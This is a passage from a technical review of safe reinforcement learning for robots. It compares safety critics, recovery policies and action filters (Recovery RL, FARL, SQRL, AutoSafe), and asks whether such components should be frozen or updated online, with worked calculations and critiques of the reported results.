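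Online updates suit this kind of error because every missed collision goes into the safety buffer with the label 1, together with the image that the critic had scored as safe. But more data may not be enough, because the critic's input was an overhead image of 48 by 64 pixels, which may be too coarse to show how close the instrument is to an obstacle. The number of deliberate failures doesn't explain the difference between the tasks, since the robot's offline dataset was smaller than the one for Object Extraction but contained more failures. The robot result also comes from only three runs.

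With a moving arm as an obstacle, the planner was in control at only 27% of failures, so the critic missed most of the dangers that led to failure. Adding the arm changed which component was weak, even though the task, gripper and blocks stayed the same. A designer who looked only at the version without the arm would have concluded that the critic was good enough to freeze.

### How safe experience dilutes the failures

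A drawback of updating the critic online is that failures make up a smaller share of its training data as the system gets safer. At the start of the online phase in Object Extraction, 363 of the 20,000 transitions in the safety buffer are failures, so a batch of 1,000 contains about 18 on average. Suppose the system then runs for 80,000 steps without a failure. The buffer would hold 100,000 transitions but still only 363 failures, and the average batch would contain about four. To keep the average at 18, the robot would have had to topple blocks about 1,450 times in those 80,000 steps.

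These averages assume that the system draws every transition with the same probability, rather than favouring dangerous ones as intrinsic fear does.

The dilution alone is fairly mild, because the critic keeps training on the stored failures even as their weight in each update falls. Each failure appears in about one batch in 20 at the start and one in 100 at the end. With one update per step, the critic trains on each failure about 1,600 times over the 80,000 steps.

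The bigger problem starts when the buffer is full. For Object Extraction, its capacity is 100,000 transitions, which this example reaches after exactly 80,000 online steps. If each new entry then replaces the oldest one, as is usual, the offline data begin to disappear, and after another 20,000 steps they are all gone. If there has still been no failure, every transition in the buffer now has c = 0, and the recursion that trains the critic becomes

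Q(s,a) = γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

Since γ is less than 1, the only solution is Q = 0 in every situation the buffer covers. Because the protection had worked, training would move the critic's risk estimates towards zero, and the gate would stop intervening until blocks fell over again. A permanent store for the 363 failures, like the danger buffer in intrinsic fear, would prevent this. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a buffer of a million transitions, which only postpones the problem.

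### A moving target for the task policy

Updates to the safety components also affect the task policy, because the gate changes what its actions do. If P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, then the task policy experiences these probabilities instead:

- P(s′|s,a), if Q(s,a) ≤ ε
- P(s′|s,a_rec), if Q(s,a) > ε

This rule depends on the critic, the threshold and the recovery policy. If all three are frozen, the rule never changes, and the task policy learns in a fixed environment, as standard reinforcement learning theory requires. The reward function is the same with and without the gate, so any improvement the task policy makes in this filtered environment also improves the whole system.

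Thananjeyan and colleagues make this argument themselves, but it doesn't cover the algorithm they recommend, which can change the rule at every step of an episode.

The practical problem is that updating the safety critic can make relabelled data out of date. Suppose nudging the red block from the left scores 0.36, just above a threshold of 0.35. The gate blocks the nudge, and the task buffer records that it leads to a retreat. After one more update, the critic scores the same nudge at 0.34, and the gate allows it. The old record is now wrong, but the task policy keeps training on it for as long as it stays in the buffer, which can be 100,000 steps, and may therefore avoid a nudge that would work. Relabelled records don't go out of date this way when the safety components are frozen.

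In the ablation on Object Extraction, the version with updates still did better, so the benefit of better safety components apparently outweighed the harm from changing them at every step. A system that starts with a good critic has less to gain from updates, which could then do more harm than good.

### What a perfect filter would guarantee

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has since formalized the argument for a fixed environment. It proves that, with a perfect filter, blocking unsafe actions during training need not leave the agent with a worse final policy, contrary to a common belief.

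Their definition of a perfect filter starts from the safe set, which is the largest set of states that some controller can stay inside forever without a failure. For a car near a wall, it contains the states that leave enough room to brake. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in the safe set. A perfect filter then has two properties:

- Whatever the task policy proposes, the action that runs is safe.
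- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The second property makes the filter "least-restrictive", meaning it never blocks anything unnecessarily. Oh and colleagues prove three results for training that starts in the safe set. First, the system never fails, however bad the task policy is. Second, any learning algorithm that converges in an ordinary fixed environment also converges in the filtered one. Third, if the learned policy's reward is within some margin of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within the same margin of the best policy that never fails.

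The last result holds because a policy that only takes safe actions never triggers the filter, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The highest reward possible in the filtered environment is therefore at least what the best safe policy can earn, and it can't be more because every action that runs there is safe. The task policy doesn't need any information about the filter, as long as it trains with the filter in place and learns from the actions it proposes, which Recovery RL achieves by relabelling.

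A learned filter falls short of these assumptions in several ways:

| Assumption in the proof | Recovery RL |
|---|---|
| The filter never runs an unsafe action | The critic misses some dangers, and nothing checks the recovery action |
| The filter never blocks a safe action | The critic raises false alarms |
| Safe actions carry no risk of failure at all | The gate accepts a Q of up to 0.05 to 0.35, depending on the task |
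| The filter stays the same | The critic and the recovery policy keep changing |
| The environment stays the same | True in the simulator, but doubtful for a robot that wears out |

The theorem requires zero risk, but in two of Recovery RL's navigation tasks, the noise in the agent's movements follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit. Every action therefore has a tiny probability of ending in an obstacle, so strictly speaking the safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply.

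These departures have different consequences. If a filter is imperfect but frozen, the task policy still learns in a fixed environment and the convergence result still holds, but the task policy converges to the best policy for that particular filter. If the filter blocks the nudge from the left, the robot will never learn to use it. If the filter misses a danger on a high-reward route, the task policy may learn to take that route. Freezing the filter makes these mistakes permanent. Updating it can correct them, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that the task policy will converge.

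The theorem also suggests a way to make frozen components last longer. Whether a state belongs to the safe set depends on what the best possible controller could do from there, not on the current task policy. Oh and colleagues note that designers have to compute such a filter only once for any number of task policies, as long as the environment and the definition of failure stay the same. Recovery RL's critic, by contrast, can become outdated just because the task policy has changed through learning. A designer who wants to freeze a critic would do better to train it to predict whether the recovery policy could still prevent a failure after a given action. The correct prediction would then stay the same when the task policy changed, although the critic could still be wrong in situations that its training data didn't cover.

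Oh and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, the car must reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. They used two filters that share a learned fallback policy. One uses a learned estimate of safety, much like a safety critic. The other simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can still reach a known safe state, such as standing still.

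With the simulating filter, the car had no failures in five runs of each task. The filter with the learned estimate allowed some failures, but fewer than either method without a filter. With either filter, final rewards matched or exceeded those of the other methods. The first result depends on a simulator that predicts the car's movements correctly, which a robot in a warehouse rarely has. Oh and colleagues also trained their filters in simulation, where the car could fail as often as necessary, so their experiments show what a frozen filter can do when failures are plentiful.

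### Weak learning signals behind a hard gate

The theorem covers only where learning ends up, not how long it takes. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a gate that replaces whole actions can slow the task policy's learning.

Many algorithms improve the task policy by estimating how the expected reward would change if the action changed slightly. This doesn't work when the gate replaces the action, because the executed action no longer depends on the proposal. Suppose the task policy proposes moving the gripper towards a neighbouring block at 5, 10 or 15 centimetres per second, and the gate replaces all three with the same retreat. The outcome is identical each time, so the data do not show that 5 was closer to being acceptable than 15. Relabelling teaches the task policy that all three proposals are bad, but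 not whether a slower or faster one would be better, so it has to find an allowed action by chance.

Cao and colleagues add that the sudden jump at the threshold makes the estimates of future reward noisier. Both effects are compatible with the theorem, since identical outcomes for blocked actions don't change which policy is best. Other effects can outweigh them in practice. In Oh and colleagues' circle task, the car learned much faster with the simulating filter than without any filter, probably because it no longer spent time driving into the wall. The slowdown should matter most when the gate intervenes often, as in the early stages of the maze.

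As an alternative to the gate, Cao and colleagues propose a system called AutoSafe, which blends the two actions:

executed action = (1 − λ) × task action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. At λ = 0.5, a one-centimetre change in the proposed movement still changes the executed movement by half a centimetre, so the task policy can learn which direction is better. The blend also shrinks the random variation that the task policy uses to explore, so the system explores less near danger. Cao and colleagues report that, in simulation, AutoSafe was as safe as standard filters and matched or beat other safe learning methods on task performance. They also trained it on a real cart-pole.

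Blending can fail when the two policies avoid an obstacle in opposite directions. If the task policy steers left around a pillar and the safe policy steers right, the average of the two actions leads straight into it. The formula for λ assumes that safety changes roughly linearly between the two actions, which isn't true here. The design allows for a hard override as a backstop.

Blending would also reduce the moving-target problem for a system that keeps updating its critic. Under Recovery RL's gate, the change in the critic's score from 0.36 to 0.34 replaced a retreat with a nudge. If λ depended smoothly on that score, the same update would change the executed movement only slightly, and the old records in the task buffer would still be nearly right. However, Cao and colleagues take their safe policy from conventional control design, so their results don't show how well blending works when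 the safety components are still learning.

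## FARL: freezing the safety components because failures are few

Recovery RL updates its safety components at every step. FARL (failure-aware offline-to-online reinforcement learning), by Li and colleagues, instead trains a recovery policy and a world model offline, then holds both fixed while the task policy learns online. FARL is the system from the opening example, in which a Franka arm pushes a fragile object around a wall.

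On the real arm, FARL had 73.1% fewer failures on average than the same learning algorithm without any protection. Li and colleagues say that freezing the recovery policy made exploration safer, but they give no numbers for a version that kept updating it. So the results show that frozen safety components can be much better than none, but not that freezing them is better than updating them.

### Three kinds of demonstration

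FARL's offline phase uses three sets of demonstrations. In simulation, they look like this:

| Demonstrations | Content | Component trained | Amount per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Completing the task, though not very well | Task policy, world model | 20 trajectories |
| Recovery | Moving away from a near-failure | Recovery policy | 120 trajectories |
| Failure | Runs that contain a failure | World model | 20,000 to 200,000 transitions |

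A script produced the recovery demonstrations. Li and colleagues collected the failures by running the pretrained task policy with added noise and keeping the runs that went wrong. They wanted these failures to resemble the ones that exploration would cause later. Recovery RL's navigation data, by contrast, came from driving straight at the nearest obstacle.

On the real arm, an operator recorded 40 to 80 trajectories by remote control, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each kind of demonstration. To record failures, the operator steered the arm into the accidents it seemed likely to have on its own. At five decisions a second, 20 minutes is at most 6,000 time steps, less than a third of the smallest failure set in simulation.

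In both cases, the failures come from the task policy as it was before the online phase. If the policy later finds a new route around the wall, the failures on that route may be quite different.

Both policies first learn to copy the demonstrated actions, then train further on the stored data with the objective of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An action's advantage is how much more future reward it brings than the policy's average action in the same state. The objective also limits the size of each update. At a common setting, making a good action more than 20% more likely in one round does not improve the objective any further.

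### Simulating the next few steps

Before each action runs, the world model checks it as follows:

1. It compresses the current state into a short list of numbers.
2. From this list and the proposed action, it predicts whether a failure occurs and what the next list will be.
3. It converts the next list back into a state, and the task policy chooses an action for that state.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of time steps and adds up the predicted failures, with later ones discounted.

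If the sum exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Unlike the recursion that trains Recovery RL's critic, this sum doesn't stop at the first failure. With γ = 0.8, if the model predicts that the object will touch the wall for three steps, starting two steps from now, the sum is 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41 ≈ 1.56. Long contact therefore raises the sum more than a brief touch does, and because the sum can exceed 1, the threshold is not a limit on a probability.

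Li and colleagues found that a short prediction horizon was enough for their manipulation tasks. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors build up, and a short horizon limits this. But the gate can't react to anything beyond the horizon.

The model also learns to predict the reward and the value of each state, although the gate uses neither prediction. Li and colleagues added these predictions to keep the model from overfitting to patterns in the failures. Every transition has a reward, so the model has plenty to learn from even when the dataset contains few collisions.

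This design also lets a frozen component account for changes in the task policy. Suppose the task policy learns to slow down before it reaches the wall. A frozen version of Recovery RL's critic would still score the approach as if the old, fast push came next. FARL's world model makes its predictions using the current task policy's actions, so its estimate accounts for the slower push without retraining. The model still becomes unreliable when the new policy reaches situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, or when the object or the table changes.

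### The reason for freezing

Li and colleagues write that they avoided fine-tuning the recovery policy online because failure data were limited. Referring to the real robot, they write, "We observed that this enhances the safe exploration of the task policy". They repeat the remark in slightly different words in a later, shorter version of the paper, but neither version includes a measurement of the effect.

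The argument for freezing components because failures are scarce is strongest for the part of the world model that predicts failures, which can learn what a collision looks like only from collisions. The argument is weaker for the part that predicts movement, which could learn from every push, including the safe ones. Li and colleagues give only a general reason for freezing the world model, which is to keep failures low during exploration.

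The recovery policy is in between. It gets new data whenever the gate intervenes, and if 95% of interventions succeed, it sees 19 successes for each failure. These data could make successful escapes quicker or smoother, but they contain much less information about failed escapes, which a designer most wants to fix. PPO also improves a policy by trying variations of its actions, so using it to update the recovery policy would mean experimenting right next to the wall.

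### How recoveries train the task policy

Another reason to keep the recovery policy fixed is that the task policy learns from the recovery policy's actions. When the gate replaces a push with a retreat, FARL records the retreat in the task policy's data, together with the reward and the state that followed, whereas Recovery RL records the push.

If the retreat has a positive advantage, PPO makes the task policy more likely to retreat in that situation. The task policy gradually learns to do by itself what the recovery policy would have done, so the gate intervenes less often. But if the recovery policy always pulls the object further back than necessary, the task policy may learn to do that too.

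If the retreat has a negative advantage, the task policy becomes less likely to retreat. The blocked push isn't in the data, so nothing makes the push less likely. Thananjeyan and colleagues solved this problem by relabelling. FARL's task policy can already do the task when the online phase starts, which may be why it works without relabelling.

PPO's objective also assumes that the recent task policy chose the actions in the data, but during recoveries the recovery policy chooses them. Updating the recovery policy would add to this mismatch, because its response to the same situation could change from week to week. This is a plausible explanation for the remark about safer exploration, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

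### Results in simulation

To test FARL, Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four tasks for a simulated robot arm. They adapted them from MetaWorld, a standard collection of manipulation tasks, by adding accidents that would require a person to step in:

- In Bounded Push, the arm pushes a puck to a target and must keep it inside a boundary.
- In Bounded Soccer, it hits a ball into a goal and must keep the ball inside a boundary.
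- Fragile Push Wall is the simulated version of the task with the fragile object and the wall.
- In Obstructed Push, it pushes an object to a target without hitting a vase.

FARL was mainly compared with Uni-O4, the algorithm it extends, which has no gate or recovery policy. Across a million online steps per task, FARL had on average 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure, and up to 65.8% fewer. The larger reductions were in Bounded Soccer and Obstructed Push. FARL's task rewards were similar or higher.

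Li and colleagues then replaced one component at a time. In one variant, Recovery RL's safety critic took the place of the world model in the gate. In the other, a planner took the place of the recovery policy. It used the world model to simulate many random action sequences, discarded those above the safety threshold, and chose the one with the highest expected reward from the rest. The table gives the number of failure episodes and the spread between runs, rounded to whole numbers:

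| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 ± 52 | 1,251 ± 293 | 1,112 ± 180 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 ± 121 | 1,687 ± 131 | 2,023 ± 280 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 ± 43 | 4,234 ± 57 | 3,753 ± 13 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 ± 711 | 2,175 ± 128 | 2,229 ± 727 |

FARL has the lowest average in every row, but the differences are much larger than the spreads only in Bounded Soccer and Fragile Push Wall. In Obstructed Push, FARL leads the other critic by 260 episodes, while its own results vary by 711. Li and colleagues report using three random seeds for another comparison, and these averages are also consistent with three runs, since they all end in .00 or .67 before rounding.

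In Bounded Soccer, the critic from Recovery RL led to 92% more failures and the planner to 130% more. The ball keeps rolling after a kick, so a small error in the prediction or the escape can be enough to lose it. The planner's result is the opposite of what Thananjeyan and colleagues found in Object Extraction, where planning worked much better than a learned recovery network. Their network had to discover escapes by minimising the critic's output, whereas FARL's recovery policy starts from 120 demonstrated escapes. Recovery RL's planner also minimises risk, while this one maximises reward among the sequences that seem safe. If the world model wrongly predicts that a dangerous kick is safe, this planner may well choose it for its reward.

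Learning from demonstrations also makes FARL's recovery policy less dependent on the safety critic. A team could retrain the world model without ending up with a recovery policy optimised for the old one.

The paper also compares FARL with PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CPO, three methods that build the safety limit into the task policy's own training. All three started from the same pretrained policy as FARL. Their average returns (total reward per episode) ranged from −995 to 693, compared with 1,227 to 4,594 for FARL. Li and colleagues suspect that these methods push the policy away from what it learned offline. The results cover only returns, so they don't show whether FARL also had fewer failures.

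### Failures were not scarce in the simulator

With its protection on, FARL still had about 900 to 3,400 failure episodes per task. It had one every 295 steps in Fragile Push Wall, and even in Bounded Soccer it had one every 1,140.

Recovery RL trained its critic for Object Extraction on 363 recorded failures and then kept updating it. A FARL run in simulation produces two to nine times as many failures during the online phase, not counting the failure demonstrations, so limited data can't be the reason to freeze the safety components there. Simulated accidents also do no harm, so the simulator would have been a good place to test whether updates help.

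The counts are totals for the whole run, so they don't show when failures happened. Timing matters for a frozen system because if the world model or the recovery policy goes out of date, failures should become more frequent late in training, or at least stop falling. A total of 3,393 could come from a system that fails mostly at the start and then improves, or from one that gets worse as the task policy moves away from the demonstrations. Unlike Recovery RL's records, the totals also don't separate failures where the gate missed the danger from those the recovery policy couldn't prevent.

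### Results on the Franka arm

Li and colleagues then trained the real arm on three tasks for 50 episodes each, once with FARL and once with Uni-O4. The first task was the one with the fragile object and the wall. In the second, the arm pushed an object to a target while a person moved a decorative flower around in its way. In the third, it kicked a ball towards a target on uneven turf, where even a straight kick could send the ball in an unexpected direction.

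FARL reduced failures by an average of 73.1% over the three tasks. The paper's chart counts state-action pairs, or time steps, that qualify as failures, while Li and colleagues' project page shows the same comparison as a count of failures. The two counts can differ because an object that touches the wall for a second could add five time steps to the total but only breaks once. The number of accidents that a person had to deal with may therefore have fallen by more or less than 73.1%.

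On the real arm, the scarcity of failures is a much better reason to freeze the safety components. If the unprotected system failed in all 50 episodes, and each failure ended its episode, a 73.1% reduction would leave 13 failures to learn from. A lower starting rate would leave fewer. A team would also have only these failures for checking an update, and even 50 episodes without a failure would only rule out failure rates above 5.8%.

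The returns before and after the 50 episodes were:

| Task | System | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile object and wall | Uni-O4 | 343.28 ± 121.23 | 369.15 ± 8.93 | +7.5% |
| | FARL | 349.95 ± 123.12 | 363.65 ± 14.38 | +3.9% |
| Moving flower | Uni-O4 | 262.62 ± 129.59 | 308.29 ± 79.83 | +17.4% |
| | FARL | 321.49 ± 149.57 | 384.52 ± 87.45 | +19.6% |
| Ball on turf | Uni-O4 | 512.79 ± 143.34 | 615.97 ± 103.20 | +20.1% |
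| | FARL | 578.77 ± 133.80 | 638.96 ± 91.59 | +10.4% |

Li and colleagues summarise this as an 11.3% improvement in performance, which is the average of FARL's three gains over its own starting point. The same calculation gives a larger improvement, 15.0%, for Uni-O4, the unprotected system.

FARL finished with the higher return on two of the three tasks, but it started higher on both. Its lead shrank from 66 points to 23 on the task with the ball and grew from 59 to 76 on the task with the flower. On the task with the wall, Uni-O4 finished 5.5 points ahead, which is less than either system's spread.

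The different starting returns are odd, because Li and colleagues say on the project page that both systems began with the same pretrained policy. The gap may be due to chance, since the starting returns varied by more than 100 points, or FARL's gate may already have been active during the first measurement and prevented some failures. Either way, a 76-point lead after training is weak evidence when two systems with the same policy were 59 points apart before it. The returns suggest that the protection did little harm to task performance, but they don't show that it helped the arm learn.

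These sessions were also an easy test for frozen components. The operator recorded demonstrations for each task separately, so the world model's training data probably included the flower and the turf. The task policy had little time to change in fifty episodes, and PPO keeps each update small. A robot that learns for months could move much further from its demonstrations.

### The missing comparison

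None of these experiments compares frozen and updated versions of the same component. Uni-O4 has no safety components, and the two ablations swap in a different critic or recovery policy without testing whether it should keep learning. Li and colleagues also don't say whether Recovery RL's critic kept learning online when they put it into FARL. If they froze it, they tested it without the updates that its designers recommend. If they updated it, the variant differs from FARL in two ways, and either could have caused the extra failures.

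Neither FARL's project page nor the main experiments in SEVI compare frozen safety components with ones that keep learning. On the project page, Li and colleagues show videos of full training sessions and a chart of failures, but only for FARL and Uni-O4. In SEVI, Shithil and Liu gave the same offline-trained recovery policy to every variant that used one. The closest evidence is still Recovery RL's ablation, where freezing both the critic and the recovery policy made the results somewhat worse on one simulated task.

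The remark about safer exploration may well be correct. Researchers who work with a robot every day can notice when an updated recovery policy starts to behave badly, and may stop the experiment before it produces a publishable result. But the remark omits how often they tried updating the policy, which algorithm they used, and whether they mixed the old demonstrations into the new data. A recovery policy that gets worse after training on ten recent interventions might have improved if it had been trained on those ten together with the original 120 demonstrations.

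FailureBench could supply most of the missing evidence. A team could run each task in four versions: with both components frozen, with only the world model updated, with only the recovery policy updated, and with both updated. If the spreads in the table are standard deviations, the team would need about eight runs per version in Bounded Soccer and about 55 in Obstructed Push to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in failures. These estimates are rough because three runs are too few to measure a spread well.

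The same test on the real arm would take many episodes. A team would need about 200 with each version, four times as many as Li and colleagues ran per task, to have an 80% chance of detecting that updates cut the share of failed episodes from 20% to 10%. To detect a cut from 2% to 1%, it would need more than 2,000 with each version.

### What the theorem assumes about recovery

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why replacing risky actions should increase the reward as well as safety. They call an action risky if the predicted failures exceed the gate's threshold, and safe otherwise. The theorem makes three assumptions:

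- The task policy sometimes proposes risky actions. Let p be the average share of its proposals that are risky.
- The recovery policy chooses a safe action with a probability of at least 1 − e, in any state. Here e is the recovery error.
- Safe actions have a higher advantage than risky ones, by at least δ on average.

The improvement from FARL, ΔJ_FARL, is then bounded as follows:

ΔJ_FARL ≥ ΔJ_baseline + p δ (1 − e) − O(e)

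ΔJ_baseline is the improvement without protection, and O(e) is a cost that grows at most in proportion to the recovery error.

If p = 0.1, δ = 2 and e = 0.05, the task policy proposes ten risky actions in 100 decisions, and the gate replaces all of them. On average, 9.5 of the replacements are safe, and each safe one is worth 2 more than the action it replaced. The gain is therefore 19 over 100 decisions, or 0.1 × 2 × 0.95 = 0.19 per decision, before counting the last term.

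The proof sketch doesn't work out the last term, but its size is easy to see. In the remaining 5% of interventions, the recovery policy also chooses a risky action, which may be worse than the one it replaced. The task policy might have grazed the wall, for example, and the recovery policy might swing the object straight into it. If L is the average amount by which such an action is worse, the gain per decision is at least

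p [δ (1 − e) − L e]

With L = 10, the half intervention in 100 decisions that goes wrong costs 5, and the gain falls from 0.19 to 0.14.

The assumption about δ can fail because advantage measures task reward, not safety. Suppose a tight path around the wall earns 5 more reward than a wide one, but has a 10% chance of a collision that loses 30. The tight path is still worth 2 more on average, so δ is −2, and each successful intervention makes the arm safer but reduces its reward. The assumption holds only where the expected loss of reward from failures exceeds the gain from the shortcut.

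The January version of the theorem has another gap: it compares the average safe action with the average risky one, but the recovery policy may choose a safe action well below average, such as a long retreat. Li and colleagues corrected this in the later version by comparing the safe actions the recovery policy takes with the risky actions the task policy proposes.

The result is also narrower than "policy improvement" suggests. In the proof sketch, ΔJ_baseline is the average advantage of the task policy's own actions, which is zero by definition. So the theorem compares the actions the arm carries out with and without the gate. It doesn't establish what the task policy learns from them, so Uni-O4's larger average gain on the real arm doesn't contradict it.

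### When the recovery error grows

The theorem applies the same e to every state, but a recovery policy trained on a limited set of demonstrations will be better in some places than in others. Suppose its error is 0.05 in situations that resemble the demonstrations and 0.5 in new ones. As the task policy explores, a growing share of the interventions takes place in new situations. With p = 0.1 and δ = 2 as before, the guaranteed gain per decision becomes:

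| Interventions in new situations | Average recovery error | Gain if L = 0 | Gain if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.185 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.15 | −0.13 |

If a failed recovery is no worse than the action it replaced (L = 0), a frozen recovery policy loses value slowly and never does harm. If a failed recovery is much worse, the guarantee disappears once the error reaches δ/(δ + L), which is one in six for L = 10. A negative number in the last column doesn't prove that the gate makes things worse, since the theorem gives only a lower limit, but the designer can no longer use the theorem to argue for keeping the gate.

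A frozen recovery policy can also become less reliable in familiar situations. Whether its action counts as safe depends on what the world model predicts will happen when the task policy takes over again immediately afterwards. Suppose the recovery policy pulls the object five centimetres back from the wall. That is enough if the task policy then pushes slowly. If the task policy has since learned to push twice as fast, the same five centimetres may be too little, in which case e goes up even though the recovery policy hasn't changed.

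Learning can also make recovery errors matter less. If the task policy learns to avoid risky actions, the recovery policy acts less often and p falls. At p = 0.01, the gain in the first row with L = 10 drops from 0.14 to 0.014, and the loss in the last row drops from 0.13 to 0.013. Safety therefore depends on whether p falls faster than e rises.

The bound depends only on the size of e, so it favours neither freezing nor updating in itself. An update that lowers the error from 0.14 to 0.05 raises the gain for L = 10 from 0.03 to 0.14, but an update that causes regressions can remove that gain. A team can estimate e from interventions, which are more common than failures. It takes 59 successful recoveries in a row to be 95% confident that the error is below 5%. With a frozen recovery policy, the team can collect these over several weeks, as long as the task policy and the surroundings change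 little. After an update to the recovery policy, the team has to start counting again.

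## A frozen safety policy for a cart-pole and a drone: when the pre-training falls short

FARL's recovery policy stayed fixed while the task policy learned, but its demonstrations came from the same tasks it later protected. In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues had tried the harder problem of using a safety critic in a task it had not been trained on. Their system, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), has a critic and a gate but no recovery policy. It picks a safe enough action from several that the task policy proposes, much as Bharadhwaj and colleagues' system does.

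### What SQRL's critic gained and cost

SQRL's published procedure for the new task keeps the critic frozen. After each step, it adjusts only the task policy and two weights, which control how random the policy is and how heavily risky proposals are penalised. During pre-training, the critic is updated on fresh episodes in every round.

Other parts of the paper fit this less well. The safety proof assumes that the critic matches each new version of the policy, but a frozen critic will stop matching as the policy changes. An appendix also reports that SQRL earned a higher task reward with online training of the critic than without it, because the critic was less pessimistic. But the caption places that training in the pre-training phase, and the paper also uses "online" for a small buffer of recent episodes. The comparison is probably about how to pre-train a critic, so it's weak evidence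 for updating one later.

The transfer worked well for a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. While learning the faster gait, the robot fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often with the same learning algorithm but no critic. The critic also made learning faster and steadier, since a fall ends the episode and reduces the reward. Srinivasan and colleagues report that SQRL also worked with 25% more friction at the feet.

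A simulated five-fingered hand learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn, and the new task required a further eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the algorithm without a critic ended up better at rotating it. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the critic as overly cautious on this task.

One possible reason is that the critic's estimates still reflect the policy it was pre-trained with. A policy that has become better at holding the cube can safely take actions that would once have made it drop the cube, but a frozen critic keeps blocking them.

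### A critic that measures the way back to safety

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert avoid this problem in *Learning to Explore when Mistakes are Not Allowed* (2025). They trained a recovery policy, which they call a safety policy, in simulation, then froze it and its critics and let a new task policy explore. The critics estimate how well the recovery policy could rescue the system from the current state. As with the filters in Oh and colleagues' theorem, the correct estimate doesn't depend on the task policy.

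The task policy has to learn many goals at once. In the first environment, a cart must move to any given position on a 4.8-metre track while balancing a pole. In the second, a simulated Skydio X2 drone must fly to any point inside a box six metres wide. A failure occurs when the cart leaves the track or the pole tips by more than about 23 degrees, or when the drone leaves the box or tilts by more than 30 degrees.

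Neither the cart-pole nor the drone has a safe emergency stop. The Franka arm can usually stop short of the wall without breaking anything, but the pole falls if the cart stops pushing, and the drone drops if its motors stop. Random actions also lead to failure. The recovery policy therefore has to steer actively, and there is no simple fallback if it steers badly.

During pre-training, the recovery policy earned a reward of 1 for every step in a small region around balance, and 0 everywhere else. This makes it possible to convert its expected reward into a time. If the policy needs n steps to reach the region and then stays there, the discounted reward adds up to

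γⁿ / (1 − γ)

The experiments use γ = 0.99, so the sum is 100 if the system is already in the region, 74 if it is 30 steps away, and 49.5 if it is 70 steps away. If the recovery policy fails before the system reaches the region, the sum is 0. The gate converts the critics' estimates into a number of steps, which it uses as its measure of risk. For a cautious estimate, it averages the worst 10% of outcomes that the critics predict.

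Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a state just past the limit can look almost as safe as one just inside it. To counter this, a second set of critics estimates how close the system will come to a limit during the recovery. If the predicted path goes more than 90% of the way from the centre to a limit, the gate sets the risk to 500 steps, the length of an episode.

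### Two thresholds

The gate has one threshold for taking control from the task policy and a lower or equal one for giving it back. With thresholds of 70 and 30 steps, the recovery policy takes over when it would need an estimated more than 70 steps to reach safety, and it keeps control until the task policy proposes an action with an estimate below 30. Between the thresholds, the policy in control stays in control, which prevents rapid switching.

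The two tests score different actions. While the task policy is in control, the gate scores the action the recovery policy would take in the current state, not the one the task policy is about to take. The gate therefore detects a dangerous push only after it has run, one step later than if it had scored the task policy's action.

On the cart-pole, the thresholds had a large effect:

| Take over above | Give back below | Failures | Goals reached |
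|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 30 steps | None in any run | Very few |
| 70 steps | 70 steps | Far too many | More |
| 70 steps | 30 steps | 0 to 27 per run | About 70% |

The last two rows use the same rule for taking over, so the difference in failures comes from when the gate gives control back. With a single threshold of 70, the task policy can resume as soon as the situation is barely acceptable, and may immediately put the cart back in danger.

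On the drone, by contrast, equal thresholds were safest, and a gap between them seemed to make the flight much less stable. The second set of critics worked best on the cart-pole when used both to train the recovery policy and in the gate. On the drone, using them only in the gate gave the fewest failures, but the system then reached fewer goals. A team can't assume these settings will suit another machine, and would have to tune them before deployment, while failures do no harm.

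### Failures and goals reached

The baseline, which had no safety components, was soft actor-critic combined with hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats a failed attempt as a success for whatever goal the system happened to reach. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pre-trained four recovery policies for the cart-pole and three for the drone, and used each in three exploration runs.

| | Cart-pole | Drone |
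|---|---|---|
| Pre-training steps | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| Exploration steps per run | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Runs | 12 | 9 |
| Most failures in any protected run | 27 | 7 |
| Goals reached, protected | About 70% | Almost the same as the baseline, but more variable |
| Goals reached, baseline | About 98% | Not given as a number |

The paper gives no exact failure counts for the baseline, but its charts run to 500 failures for the cart-pole and 800 for the drone, so the baseline probably had hundreds. Some protected runs had none. These counts exclude failures during pre-training, which the baseline didn't need. The method moves failures into a simulator, which is worthwhile if the simulator is accurate.

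The cart-pole missed many goals because the recovery policy tended to keep the cart away from the ends of the track. A map of the results shows lower success for goals and starting positions near the ends. The gate's margin, set at 90% of the distance from the centre to the end, also contributes. The track ends 2.4 metres from the centre, so the margin is at 2.16 metres, and the experimenters chose goals up to exactly that distance. To reach the furthest goals, the cart would have to stop with almost no overshoot. A better recovery policy might brake sooner, but the cart still couldn't reach some of these goals unless the team also changed the margin.

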